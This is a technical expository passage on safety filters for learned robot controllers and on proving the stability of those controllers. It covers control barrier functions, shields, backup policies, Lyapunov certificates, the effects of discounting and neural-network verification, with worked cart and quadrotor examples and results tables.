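If a robot has several motors, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's among those that satisfy the inequality. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to lane keeping and to adaptive cruise control, where a car with limited braking force follows another car whose speed varies.

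The simpler choice h = d, the distance itself, fails because its derivative, h′ = −v, does not contain the action. The inequality becomes v ≤ κd. With κ = 5, this holds at 0.6 m and 2 m/s, so the filter would allow even full acceleration. At that speed, the inequality holds until the distance falls to 0.4 m, but the cart needs 0.5 m to stop.

The action appears only in the second derivative, h″ = u, so h has relative degree two. The relative degree is the number of times we must differentiate h before the action appears. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) deals with cases where it is greater than one. A common remedy is to treat s = κd − v as a second barrier and require s′ ≥ −κs. For the cart, this gives u ≥ 2κv − κ²d. With κ = 5, the filter would require the cart at 0.6 m and 2 m/s to brake at 5 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver, even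 though they can still stop it before the wall. With κ = 2, the brakes are strong enough for speeds up to 2 m/s, but the filter keeps the cart at least 1 m from the wall at that speed, twice as far as necessary.

The function d − v²/(2a) works because it includes the limit on braking. Finding such a function for a complicated robot is hard, and Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call this the main difficulty with control barrier functions.

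### Shields computed on a finite model

Another approach is to work out the safe actions in advance on a simplified model with finitely many states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such a filter, called a shield, from a temporal-logic requirement and a finite abstraction of the environment. They treat the problem as a game. In each round the environment makes a move, such as another car braking, and the system responds. The system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. They compute the set of all states from which the system can stay out of unsafe states forever, which is the finite version of the viable set. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in this set.

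A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the policy's chosen action if that action is unsafe. Because the safety requirement is a logical formula, a shield can also enforce rules about sequences of events. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it is opened.

The abstraction has to allow for everything the real system might do, so a coarse one makes the shield too cautious. Suppose it treats all distances from 0.5 to 0.6 m and all speeds from 2.0 to 2.1 m/s as one state. In the worst case, the cart has 0.5 m left and needs 0.55 m to stop, so the shield must keep it out of that state, even though a cart at 0.6 m and 2 m/s could stop with 0.1 m to spare. Dividing the distances and speeds into smaller cells makes the shield less cautious, but the number of cells grows exponentially with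 the number of variables, as in a grid solver. Alshiekh and colleagues limit this growth by leaving out variables that do not matter for safety.

Potok (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a shield that modelled the robot's continuous dynamics. In a simulated fire-fighting task, a learned planner chose where a drone should fly next on a grid. The shield checked each proposed flight using reachability tools and a drone model with nine state variables. It blocked unsafe flights and gave the planner a large negative reward for proposing them.

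### Keeping a way back to safety

A filter doesn't need the whole viable set if it can find one safe way to continue from the current state. Many filters therefore use a backup policy, a controller that brings the robot to a base region already proved safe, such as the states in which it stands still.

In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the policy for one step, then the backup policy for a fixed time. If the simulated robot avoids failure and ends in the base region, the filter accepts the policy's action. Otherwise it runs the backup policy, which an earlier simulation showed to be safe.

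The backup policy limits how permissive such a filter can be, so a cart whose backup policy brakes gently has to stay further from the wall. Kim and colleagues note that the filter is also cautious because it tests whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, even when the robot would be safe without it. For example, if a policy would steer a car safely around a box but the backup policy can only brake in a straight line, the filter stops the car in front of the box.

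The gatekeeper method reduces this problem by testing many switching times and choosing the latest one at which the backup policy works. For the car, it may find that the policy can run for three seconds, until the box is behind the car and braking is safe. Kim and colleagues show that model predictive shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that tests only one switching time, so gatekeeper lets the policy act in at least as many states. However, gatekeeper has to predict the policy's behaviour further ahead, and its performance depends on how far ahead it predicts.

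Backup control barrier functions combine the two ideas. Here h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup trajectory, including how far inside the base region it ends. The filter changes the policy's action just enough to keep these margins from shrinking too fast. The backup policy's action always satisfies these conditions and stays within the motors' limits, so an allowed action always exists.

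Predictive safety filters plan a new sequence of actions at every step, ending in a safe region. The filter in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) plans 10 or 20 steps ahead. Its plan must satisfy the constraints under every disturbance within a given limit, while staying as close as possible to what the policy proposed. The filter applies the first action and then plans again. Predictive filters take less preparation than other filters but more computation while the robot is running.

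### PS2-RL: learning the backup policy

Hand-designed backup policies usually work from only a small part of the viable set. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enlarged that part by training an additional backup policy with reinforcement learning. PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), also learns the backup policy, and then trains the task policy together with the filter.

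The designer first chooses a small base region around a steady state, such as hovering, and a linear controller that provably keeps the robot in it. In phase one, the program trains a network to steer the robot to this region. The reward is β^N if the robot arrives safely after N steps, where β is a number below 1, and zero if it fails on the way. The network therefore learns to bring the robot to the region safely from as many states, and as quickly, as possible.

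The filter checks this network by simulation while the robot runs, as Hsu and colleagues recommend, so nothing about the network has to be proved. A badly trained network makes the recoverable region smaller, but the filter remains valid.

In phase two, the program trains the task policy with a backup control barrier function as its last layer. This layer projects the network's output onto the nearest action that meets the barrier conditions. The projection is differentiable, so the learning algorithm accounts for the correction when it adjusts the network.

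Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which the ideal path leaves the safe set. In the lane-keeping task, the path weaves 2.5 m to each side of the centre, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the centre. In the quadrotor task, a drone with a ten-dimensional state tracks a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m, but it must stay below a 3 m ceiling. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test episodes without a violation and the typical error in following the path. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

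| Method | Lane-keeping: safe (%) | Error (m) | Quadrotor: safe (%) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8 | 0.53 | 47.3 | 1.00 |
| SAC, high penalty | 100 | 1.11 | 99.9 | 1.14 |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 30.0 | 0.52 | 58.6 | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2 | 2.51 | 70.0 | 10.62 |
| Explicit control barrier function | 100 | 1.75 | 100 | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8 | 0.68 | 100 | 1.99 |
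| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100 | 0.97 | 100 | 1.34 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100 | 0.53 | 100 | 0.59 |

Among the methods that were safe in every episode, PS2-RL with the learned backup policy had the smallest error. In the lane-keeping task, two of the penalty-based methods followed the path equally well, but only by leaving the lane. The explicit barrier function did badly on the quadrotor because its condition could use only the thrust. The drone's rotation affects its height at a higher derivative, the same problem as with h = d for the cart.

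With a learned backup policy, the quadrotor could recover from 84% of relevant states, up from 60%. Near the ceiling, the share rose from 36% to 69%. When Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer, which serves as the safety filter, after training, no quadrotor episode was safe. Every episode was safe when they added the layer only after training, but the errors were 41–45% larger than when they trained with it.

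The proof assumes that the robot's dynamics are known and deterministic, that the base region is certified, and that the robot starts in the recoverable region. The filter also checks the simulated trajectory at only a finite number of moments, which must be close enough together. A gust or a wrongly measured mass breaks the first two assumptions. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware. Still, the method handles ten state variables, about twice as many as exact grid methods can, and each decision for the quadrotor took less than a millisecond.

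### Whether filtering harms learning

Researchers have often reported that filters make learned controllers perform worse. For example, a drone's policy may steer it toward a target just outside the permitted area. At the boundary, the filter pushes the drone back and the policy steers it out again, so the drone jerks back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the problem with a small quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight slightly larger than its permitted area. They trained some policies normally and added the filter afterwards, and trained others with the filter on, a penalty for each correction, and starting states from which the filter could keep the drone safe. In simulation, training with the filter reduced the rate of change of the motor commands by up to 75% and raised the total reward by up to 7.3%. The share of training steps with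 a violation fell from 83% to 0.2%. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution.

On a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training with the filter raised the reward by up to 20% over a policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for violations. A policy trained with the penalty but without the filter came within 1.5% of the best result and flew slightly more smoothly. Because the measured model errors included many outliers, they set the disturbance limit to less than half the largest error, which made the filter's guarantee weaker than the theoretical one.

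These results suggest that performance suffers mainly when the policy has not trained with the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy trained and run with a perfect filter loses no performance in the long run. A perfect filter φ(x, u) returns u unchanged if u is certain to keep the robot in the viable set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that is. The filtered MDP is the original problem with this filter built into the environment, so when the learner chooses u, the robot executes φ(x, u) and earns the reward for that action.

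The theorem establishes that the best return in the filtered MDP equals the best return of any always-safe policy in the original problem. The filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so that policy has the same return in both, and the best filtered return is at least as high. It cannot be higher, because the robot executes only safe actions whatever the learner proposes, and these actions form a safe policy for the original problem with the same return. The filtered MDP is also an ordinary MDP, so algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs converge on it too.

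All of this assumes that a perfect filter exists. We can compute one for a small system whose dynamics we know, but larger systems need approximations, and for some robots no perfect filter exists. If gusts follow a bell curve, a drone always has a tiny chance of meeting one too strong for its motors, so no action is certain to keep it safe and the viable set is empty.

By the same argument, training with an overly cautious filter can find only the best policy that the filter permits. A cart whose filter assumes weak brakes will not learn to approach the wall quickly, however long it trains. Yun and colleagues prove a result of this kind for PS2-RL, which explains why a larger recoverable region improved performance. If a filter is too permissive, the policy may earn high reward, but the robot may fail.

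Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium. One used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or plain SAC did. The other simulated a learned backup policy until the car stopped, and had no violations in any of its five training runs on either task. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those from CPO and plain SAC. On the task of driving fast around a circle, the simulation-based filter also made learning faster, because the car spent no time on unsafe attempts. Results this good may be harder to get on robots that, unlike a car, cannot always stop safely, such as a walking robot in mid-stride.

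The theorem applies in the limit of training, so it does not contradict the reports of chattering and lost performance. Those reports involve policies trained without the filter, overly cautious filters, or training that stopped early.

### Filtering in the environment or in the policy

Even with a good filter, learning can stall because many proposals lead to the same executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. In the cart example, the filter turns every command below 3 m/s² into exactly 3. A policy that proposes full acceleration gets the same reward as one that proposes braking at 2.9 m/s², so the reward does not show which proposal is closer to safe.

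The filter can be part of the environment, as in the filtered MDP, or part of the policy, as in PS2-RL. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best return, but they are affected differently by action aliasing, where the filter maps several unsafe commands to the same safe one. If the filter is in the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value to all of those unsafe commands, so its gradient is zero across them. If the filter is in the policy, the gradient of the projection is zero. For example, when the nearest safe command is 3, proposals of 1 and 1.1 both become 3. With several motors, the gradient vanishes only in directions perpendicular to the boundary of the safe action set.

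For algorithms with stochastic policies and a critic that rates states instead of actions, putting the filter in the environment or in the policy produces identical updates. The two differ for TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. Filtering in the environment was clearly better on all but the pendulum, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. The projection's slope is exactly zero, but a learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors may leave enough slope to learn from.

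The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In theory, this does not lower the best possible return, because the policy can propose the safe action and incur no penalty. But a large penalty made the pendulum policy much worse. When the filter is part of the policy, the penalty can be added to the network's training loss, or a second critic can estimate future penalties. With these remedies, the better of the two policy-based versions always matched or beat filtering in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Filtering in the environment with a modest penalty therefore seems a sensible first choice.

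### Removing the filter after training

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter during training and then removes it. A filter is hard to run on the paper's humanoid robot, which has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. In training, a control barrier function corrects each action, and the reward penalizes the policy for violating the barrier condition and for needing a correction. With only one barrier, a simple formula gives the corrected action, so thousands of simulated robots can train at once.

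The barrier condition applies to continuous time, but a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps

h ≥ (1 − κΔt)^k h₀ − μ/(κΔt),

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The last term means that h can fall slightly below zero, but this term vanishes as the steps get shorter. They used steps of 0.005 seconds for the humanoid.

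They first tested the method on a simple simulated task in which a point moves to a goal among obstacles. The table shows the success rate in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Filter on in test | Filter off in test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

A policy trained with the filter but without the safety reward came to depend on the filter. When policies ran without a filter, most of the improvement came from training with the safety reward, and adding the filter in training raised success by less than one percentage point. The filter helped more when training and tests included random disturbances. In that case, success was 91.7% after training with both the filter and the reward, and 87.6% with the reward alone. Even for the policy trained with both, removing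 the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed indoor steps 0.3 m high and several outdoor staircases. With a policy trained without the barrier, the robot caught its feet on the indoor steps and stumbled. The paper does not give success rates for these demonstrations.

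For obstacles, the barrier function was the distance to the obstacle minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle. This choice failed for the cart, but it works in the simplified model because the action there is the robot's velocity, so the first derivative of the distance depends on the action. A real humanoid cannot change its velocity instantly, and the proof does not cover this delay.

Removing the filter also means a new constraint may require new training. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) instead uses control barrier functions to enforce constraints while a trained humanoid policy runs, including constraints specified after training. But a filter enforces only the constraints it is given. If it moves a humanoid's arm away from a shelf but has no constraint on balance, the correction itself could make the robot fall.

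## Stability: proving that a learned controller recovers from disturbances

A humanoid has to regain its balance after a shove or an awkward correction by a filter. Tests can show that its policy does this from the states tested, but a proof has to cover every state in a region. For most robots, nobody can solve the equations of motion to find where each trajectory ends. Lyapunov's method avoids the need to follow whole trajectories by checking an inequality for a single step from each state.

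### Lyapunov's conditions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, much like an energy. For an intended resting state x\*, it must satisfy three conditions throughout some region around x\*:

- V(x\*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x,
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other x.

In continuous time, the last condition becomes ∇V · f < 0, so V falls along every motion.

The proof of convergence uses a number c small enough that the states with V(x) ≤ c form a bounded set inside the region. A trajectory that starts in this set never leaves it, because V only falls. Since V cannot go below zero, it approaches some limit. If that limit were a positive number L, the state would always satisfy L ≤ V(x) ≤ c. If V and the closed loop are continuous, V falls by at least some fixed δ > 0 on each step from such states. After more than c/δ steps V would be negative, which is impossible. The limit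 is therefore zero, and the state approaches x\*. A smaller c confines the state more tightly, so small disturbances also have small effects.

Every state with V(x) ≤ c therefore belongs to the region of attraction. The proof doesn't extend to the whole region where V falls, because a trajectory could leave that region while V is still falling.

The cart that parks ten centimetres from a wall is a simple example. Let e be its distance in metres past the mark, towards the wall, and v its speed in that direction. Suppose the policy sets the acceleration to −e − v. Then V = 3e² + 2ev + 2v² is a Lyapunov function, since its rate of change is −2e² − 2v². The squared distance e² is not one, because it grows when the cart crosses the mark at speed. Every state with V below 0.025 has e below 0.1, so the cart is short of the wall. Because V decreases, a cart that crosses the mark at up to 0.11 m/s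 stays within this set and parks without a crash.

In fact, this policy can stop a cart that crosses the mark at up to 0.18 m/s. The certificate misses some of the safe states, and a different V might include more of them. Much of the work on learned certificates is a search for a V that covers as much of the true region of attraction as possible.

### Stability of a repeating motion

After a disturbance, a walking robot should return to a repeating cycle of motion rather than to a resting state. This cycle forms a closed curve in state space, called a periodic orbit, if we leave out how far the robot has travelled. Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, counts periodic orbits among the steady states whose stability engineers study.

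The definition of convergence has to change slightly. Suppose a shove delays a robot by a tenth of a second, after which it walks perfectly. It will always be a tenth of a second behind an identical robot that nobody pushed, so the difference between their states never dies away. Convergence should instead mean that the robot's distance from the closed curve shrinks to zero.

One way to check whether a gait is stable is to record the state once per stride, for example each time the left foot lands. A gait that repeats exactly gives the same state every time, so that state is a fixed point of the stride-to-stride dynamics, and Lyapunov's conditions apply to it. If each stride removes 30% of any deviation, about 3% is left after ten strides.

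### Why a high reward does not imply stability

The drone that bobs between 3 and 7 metres would get the maximum reward if it received one point for every step within 3 metres of its target height. Average costs can also hide such motion. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* that the expected cost can settle while the distribution of states keeps oscillating.

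Penalising every deviation from the target seems to fix this, but discounting can undo the fix. Consider a system with one state variable,

x' = 1.02x + u,

in which deviations grow by 2% per step without control. The cost of each step is x² + 10,000u², so control is expensive, and the discount factor is 0.95. The policy that minimises the expected discounted cost can be calculated exactly, and it leaves the system unstable.

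The calculation removes the discount by rescaling. Let y be the state at step t multiplied by 0.95^(t/2), and let w be the action multiplied by the same factor. Squaring them produces the discount 0.95^t, so the total cost is the plain sum of y² + 10,000w². The dynamics become

y' = √0.95 (1.02y + w) ≈ 0.994y + 0.975w.

The rescaled state shrinks without any control, so the optimiser has no instability to correct. Write the lowest total cost as Py². Choosing the best w at each step gives

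P = 1 + 0.988P × 10,000 / (10,000 + 0.95P),

whose positive solution is about 58.5. The best action is w = −0.0056y, which means u = −0.0056x. The original system then follows x' = 1.0144x. At 50 commands a second, a deviation doubles about once a second and grows more than a thousandfold in ten seconds.

With no discount, the best policy is about u = −0.042x, and deviations shrink by 2.2% per step. But the discounted cost of that policy is about 204 times the square of the starting deviation, compared with 86 times for no control and 58.5 times for the policy that minimises the discounted cost. A perfect learner minimising the discounted cost would therefore reject the stabilising policy as worse than no control. For this system, the optimal policy under the discounted cost is stable only if the discount factor is above 200/205, or about 0.976.

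*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) derives the continuous-time version for linear systems. If the discount has a time constant τ, rescaling shifts every growth rate by 1/(2τ), so a controller that is stable in the rescaled problem may be unstable in the real one unless τ is large enough.

Setting the discount factor close to 1 is not always practical. *Discounted LQR* (2025), a study of linear systems with quadratic costs, notes that a smaller discount factor can reduce the data a learner needs. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) shows that discounting also helps when the model is wrong, because it shrinks the effect of errors and makes the value function smoother.

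### When the value function proves stability

Many learning algorithms already train a critic to estimate future cost, so it would be convenient if the critic could also serve as a Lyapunov function. Let V(x) now be the lowest possible total cost from x, and let ℓ be the cost of the next step under the optimal policy. Then

V(x) = ℓ + γV(x').

Without discounting (γ = 1), V(x') = V(x) − ℓ, so if the cost ℓ is positive everywhere except at the target, V falls at every step until the target is reached. Shen and colleagues show that the optimal policy makes the target asymptotically stable if the cost is at least some increasing function of the distance from the target and V is at most another such function. Their theorem covers distributions of states, with a single known state as a special case.

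When γ is below 1, V falls only if ℓ > (1 − γ)V(x). In the example above, ℓ is about 1.3x² and (1 − γ)V(x) is about 2.9x², so V rises. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) has a similar condition for continuous time with random disturbances, in which the running cost must outweigh the discounted value.

The value function V can fail this test even when the closed loop is stable. For linear systems, *Discounted LQR* adds a quadratic term to V, which gives a test that succeeds exactly when the optimal closed loop is stable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) cites an earlier theorem of this type, in which the modified function proves stability for every discount factor above a threshold that depends on the system.

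These results concern the exact value function of the optimal policy. A trained critic only approximates this function, and near the goal, where V and its changes are tiny, even a small error can reverse the inequality.

### Rewards built from a Lyapunov function

A control Lyapunov function is a candidate V for a robot that has no policy yet. In every state, some action must exist that lowers V by at least a fixed fraction. Perkins and Barto used functions like this to restrict which controllers a learner could switch between. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, instead put V into the cost and leave the learner free to choose any action. Each step costs

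βV(x) + ρ max{0, V(x') − (1 − λ)V(x)},

where β and ρ are positive weights. The second term penalises any step on which V falls by less than the fraction λ.

Their proof compares the optimal policy with a controller that lowers V by at least the fraction λ at every step. Such a controller exists by assumption, and it never pays the second term. Its total discounted cost is at most

βV(x)(1 + γ(1 − λ) + γ²(1 − λ)² + …) = βV(x) / (1 − γ(1 − λ)).

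The lowest possible total, J(x), cannot be higher. It follows that βV(x) ≥ (1 − γ(1 − λ))J(x). Since J(x) equals the cost of the next step plus γJ(x'), and that step costs at least βV(x), we get

J(x') ≤ (1 − λ)J(x).

J is therefore a Lyapunov function for the optimal policy. It falls by a fraction of λ or more at each step, so the state converges exponentially to the goal, at least when it starts nearby. The result holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The proof would also work with ρ = 0, so the guarantee comes from using V as the cost. The second term may still help training.

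Discounting does no harm here because the objective has no penalty on effort. Engineers usually add one, and they also replace V with a bounded reward, β exp(−V/σ²), to make training easier. Olkin and colleagues prove stability for this version only if, close to the goal, the comparison controller's effort penalty is less than γλ/(1 − γ) times the penalty on V. With λ = 0.05, this factor is about 5 for γ = 0.99 and 0.95 for γ = 0.95. In the one-variable example, with V = x², no controller that shrinks x meets the condition, because each incurs an effort penalty of more than 4x² per step.

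The bounded reward also flattens far from the goal, so a small improvement there adds little reward. With λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the theorem covers at most the states with V below about 1.8σ², even with no penalty on control effort.

Training rarely finds the optimal policy. Olkin and colleagues prove that if a learned policy's action is always within a distance d of the optimal one, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the goal whose size depends on d. For example, if the next state is 0.9x plus an error of at most 0.01, x ends up within 0.1 of zero but may keep moving within that range indefinitely. The learned policy is then practically stable but may not be asymptotically stable.

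Nobody knows d for a trained network, because the optimal policy isn't available for comparison. A reward close to the maximum doesn't bound d either, because the policy may still act very differently from the optimal one in states it rarely visits in training, such as those after a hard shove. I think the theorem is best read as a reason to design rewards this way, since it does not certify the trained policy.

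Olkin and colleagues trained a policy with PPO to bring a cart on a track to rest. The cart's trajectories from 2,000 starting states all stayed within the theoretical bound. They also trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, using a function V that measured the deviation from a reference gait. The robot converged to the walking cycle from a standing start. This result is consistent with the theory, but the proofs don't cover it because they assume a resting point and smooth dynamics, while walking is a cycle in which velocity changes suddenly when a foot lands.

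An earlier paper, *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024), gives a condition that engineers could check on the trained policy itself. It adds a network's action to that of a linear controller designed from an approximate model. It also constructs a quadratic function V of the robot's state, such that every state with V ≤ 1 is within the safety limits. Under the linear model and controller alone, V would fall to at most αV at the next step, where α is below 1. The reward is the next V predicted this way minus the actual next V. If the reward is at least α − 1 at every step, the next V is at most αV + 1 − α. This is at most 1 if V is at most 1 now, so a robot that starts in the set V ≤ 1 never leaves it. Training encourages such rewards but cannot guarantee them in every state.

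### Training the controller and its certificate together

Another approach trains a policy network and a network for V together, then tries to prove that the trained pair satisfies Lyapunov's conditions. A successful proof applies to the trained policy itself, whether or not that policy is optimal.

The usual training loop searches for counterexamples, which are states where V fails to fall, adds them to the training data, adjusts both networks and searches again. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that this works only if the networks start from a nearly correct solution, because otherwise counterexamples appear faster than training can remove them. Their method adds an earlier stage to find that solution.

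The first stage uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. The theorem uses a function W that is zero at the goal, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. Along every motion, W must fall at the rate Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)), where Ψ is positive away from the goal. For example, a system whose state x changes at the rate −x + x³ returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1, and diverges from any start beyond that range. For this system, W = x² satisfies Zubov's equation with Ψ = 2x², and it reaches 1 at x = ±1, the edge of the region.

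Training data need to come from both sides of this edge. Training only on states inside the region would not enlarge it, while training only on states outside can make it collapse towards the goal. Random sampling fails because the region may be a tiny part of the space; for the cart-pole, it filled less than 1% of the final training box. Li and colleagues therefore use the current estimate of W to find some states inside the estimated region and others outside it, where W is as close to 1 as possible. They also enlarge the training box whenever a successful trajectory goes outside it.

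To calculate target values for W, they simulate a short piece of each trajectory and use the network's estimate for the rest, as a critic does for reward. This is faster than simulating every trajectory until it converges. The second stage then searches for counterexamples and removes them.

Both stages were necessary in tests on the cart-pole and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. With the counterexample search alone, or with random sampling in the first stage, no run produced a working result. After the first stage alone, all sampled trajectories converged, but a search still found states where V did not fall. With the full method, every run passed the counterexample search, and every cart-pole run also passed formal verification.

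Li and colleagues also found a basic error in two earlier methods, whose policies did not output the action needed to hold the robot at the goal. One released policy for the cart on a track applied a force of 0.37 at the goal instead of zero. The goal was therefore not a resting state, so no proof of convergence to it could be correct.

### How a verifier proves an inequality over a region

A neural-network verifier can prove that a function is positive at every state in a box. It calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the function over the whole box, and if that bound is positive, so is the function. A search that finds no counterexamples does not prove this, because the box contains infinitely many states.

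*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such program, α,β-CROWN, works. The program breaks a function into simple operations and bounds each one above and below by linear functions. For example, ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 1, its graph lies between the horizontal axis and the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). The program works backwards from the output, combining these bounds into one linear lower bound on the function in terms of the original state. The minimum of this bound over a box of states is easy to find because a linear function always has a minimum at a corner of the box.

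When a bound is too loose, the program splits the box and tries again. Suppose we want to prove that 0.3 − x(1 − x), whose true minimum is 0.05, is positive for all x between 0 and 1. Let y = 1 − x, so that we need an upper bound on xy. Since 1 − x and y are never negative, (1 − x)y ≥ 0, which gives xy ≤ y. But y can be as large as 1, so this only proves that the expression is at least −0.7.

Now split the range at 0.5. On the left half, x is at most 0.5 and y is at least 0.5, so (0.5 − x)(y − 0.5) ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives

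xy ≤ 0.5(x + y) − 0.25 = 0.25,

because x + y = 1. The expression is therefore at least 0.05. The same argument works on the right half, and the proof is complete. It depends on keeping track of the relation between x and y. The crude box calculation for forward reachable sets lost a similar relation between state and action, which is why its boxes grew from ±1 to ±117.

On a graphics processor, α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The set V ≤ c is generally not a box, so the program takes a box around the set and proves that every state in the box either has V above c or satisfies Lyapunov's conditions. In discrete time, it also checks that the next state stays in the box. In continuous time, it checks that no trajectory in the set crosses the box's sides.

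The other complication is that the drop in V shrinks to zero at the goal, so approximate bounds cannot prove a strict inequality there. Li and colleagues leave out a small core around the goal. They prove that every trajectory from the larger set enters the core in finite time and never leaves it, but not that the trajectory converges to the goal. In the proved examples from their 2025 paper, the core made up less than 0.1% of the certified region's volume.

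### From two dimensions to twelve

The table gives results from the 2025 paper. "Earlier" is the largest average volume of the region of attraction among the previous methods the paper compares, and "two-stage" is the average for the new method. The volumes are in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row. Running times are for α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | Earlier | Two-stage | Strongest check passed | Proof time |
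|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | Proof | 4 s |
| Cart on a track | 2 | 130 | 303 | Proof | 3 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof | 4 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | Proof | 4 s |
| Path following, wide steering limit | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | Proof | 4 s |
| Path following, tight steering limit | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | Proof | 4 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof | 21 hours |
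| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | Counterexample search | – |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | Counterexample search | 58 hours (partial) |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | Counterexample search | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | Sampled trajectories | – |

For the two-variable systems, dReal, the general-purpose solver that many earlier papers used, took between two minutes and eleven hours. α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times as fast, but its time rose from seconds with two variables to most of a day with four. As with a grid solver, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the continuous-time condition, which multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics. Linear bounds on products are loose unless the boxes are small.

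The 58-hour proof for the planar quadrotor covers only a very thin shell around the states with V ≤ 0.2 and shows that no trajectory crosses it outwards. A drone that starts inside will stay inside, but this falls short of stability because the proof doesn't establish that the drone returns to its hover point.

With twelve variables, the method failed to produce a valid certificate. Even after extended retraining, longer searches kept finding states where V did not decrease. Yet more than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged. The policy may well be stable there even though V doesn't prove it, since a trajectory can converge even if V rises for part of the way. A million successes in a row suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million starts drawn the same way would fail. This is useful evidence about typical starts, but a small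 set of failing states could still exist.

Training can also make the proof easier. The bounds that α,β-CROWN calculates are differentiable, so a learning algorithm can adjust the networks to raise the guaranteed lower bound directly. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that the planar quadrotor's certificate trained this way was five times as fast to verify as one trained with counterexamples, a modest gain compared with the exponential growth in the number of boxes.

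All of these proofs use exact equations for the robot. If engineers instead learn the dynamics from data, for example with a Gaussian process, the proof must also allow for the model's errors.

### Stability from a finite number of trials

In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to show from recorded trajectories that a system is probably stable in mean square, without using the system's equations or a verifier. Mean-square stability means that the expected squared distance from the goal tends to zero.

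Their test replaces the inequality at every state with an average. Let D(x) be the squared distance from the goal, capped at a maximum D_max, and let L be a Lyapunov candidate that is at most a constant multiple of D. Call its largest possible value L_max. The learner records M trajectories of T steps each and averages

L(x') − L(x) + αD(x)

over all the steps, where α is a small positive constant. If the average is at most −ε and T is large enough, their theorem gives a probability of stability that approaches 1 as M grows. It assumes that the distribution of states under the policy settles down at a known rate, which is itself hard to check from data.

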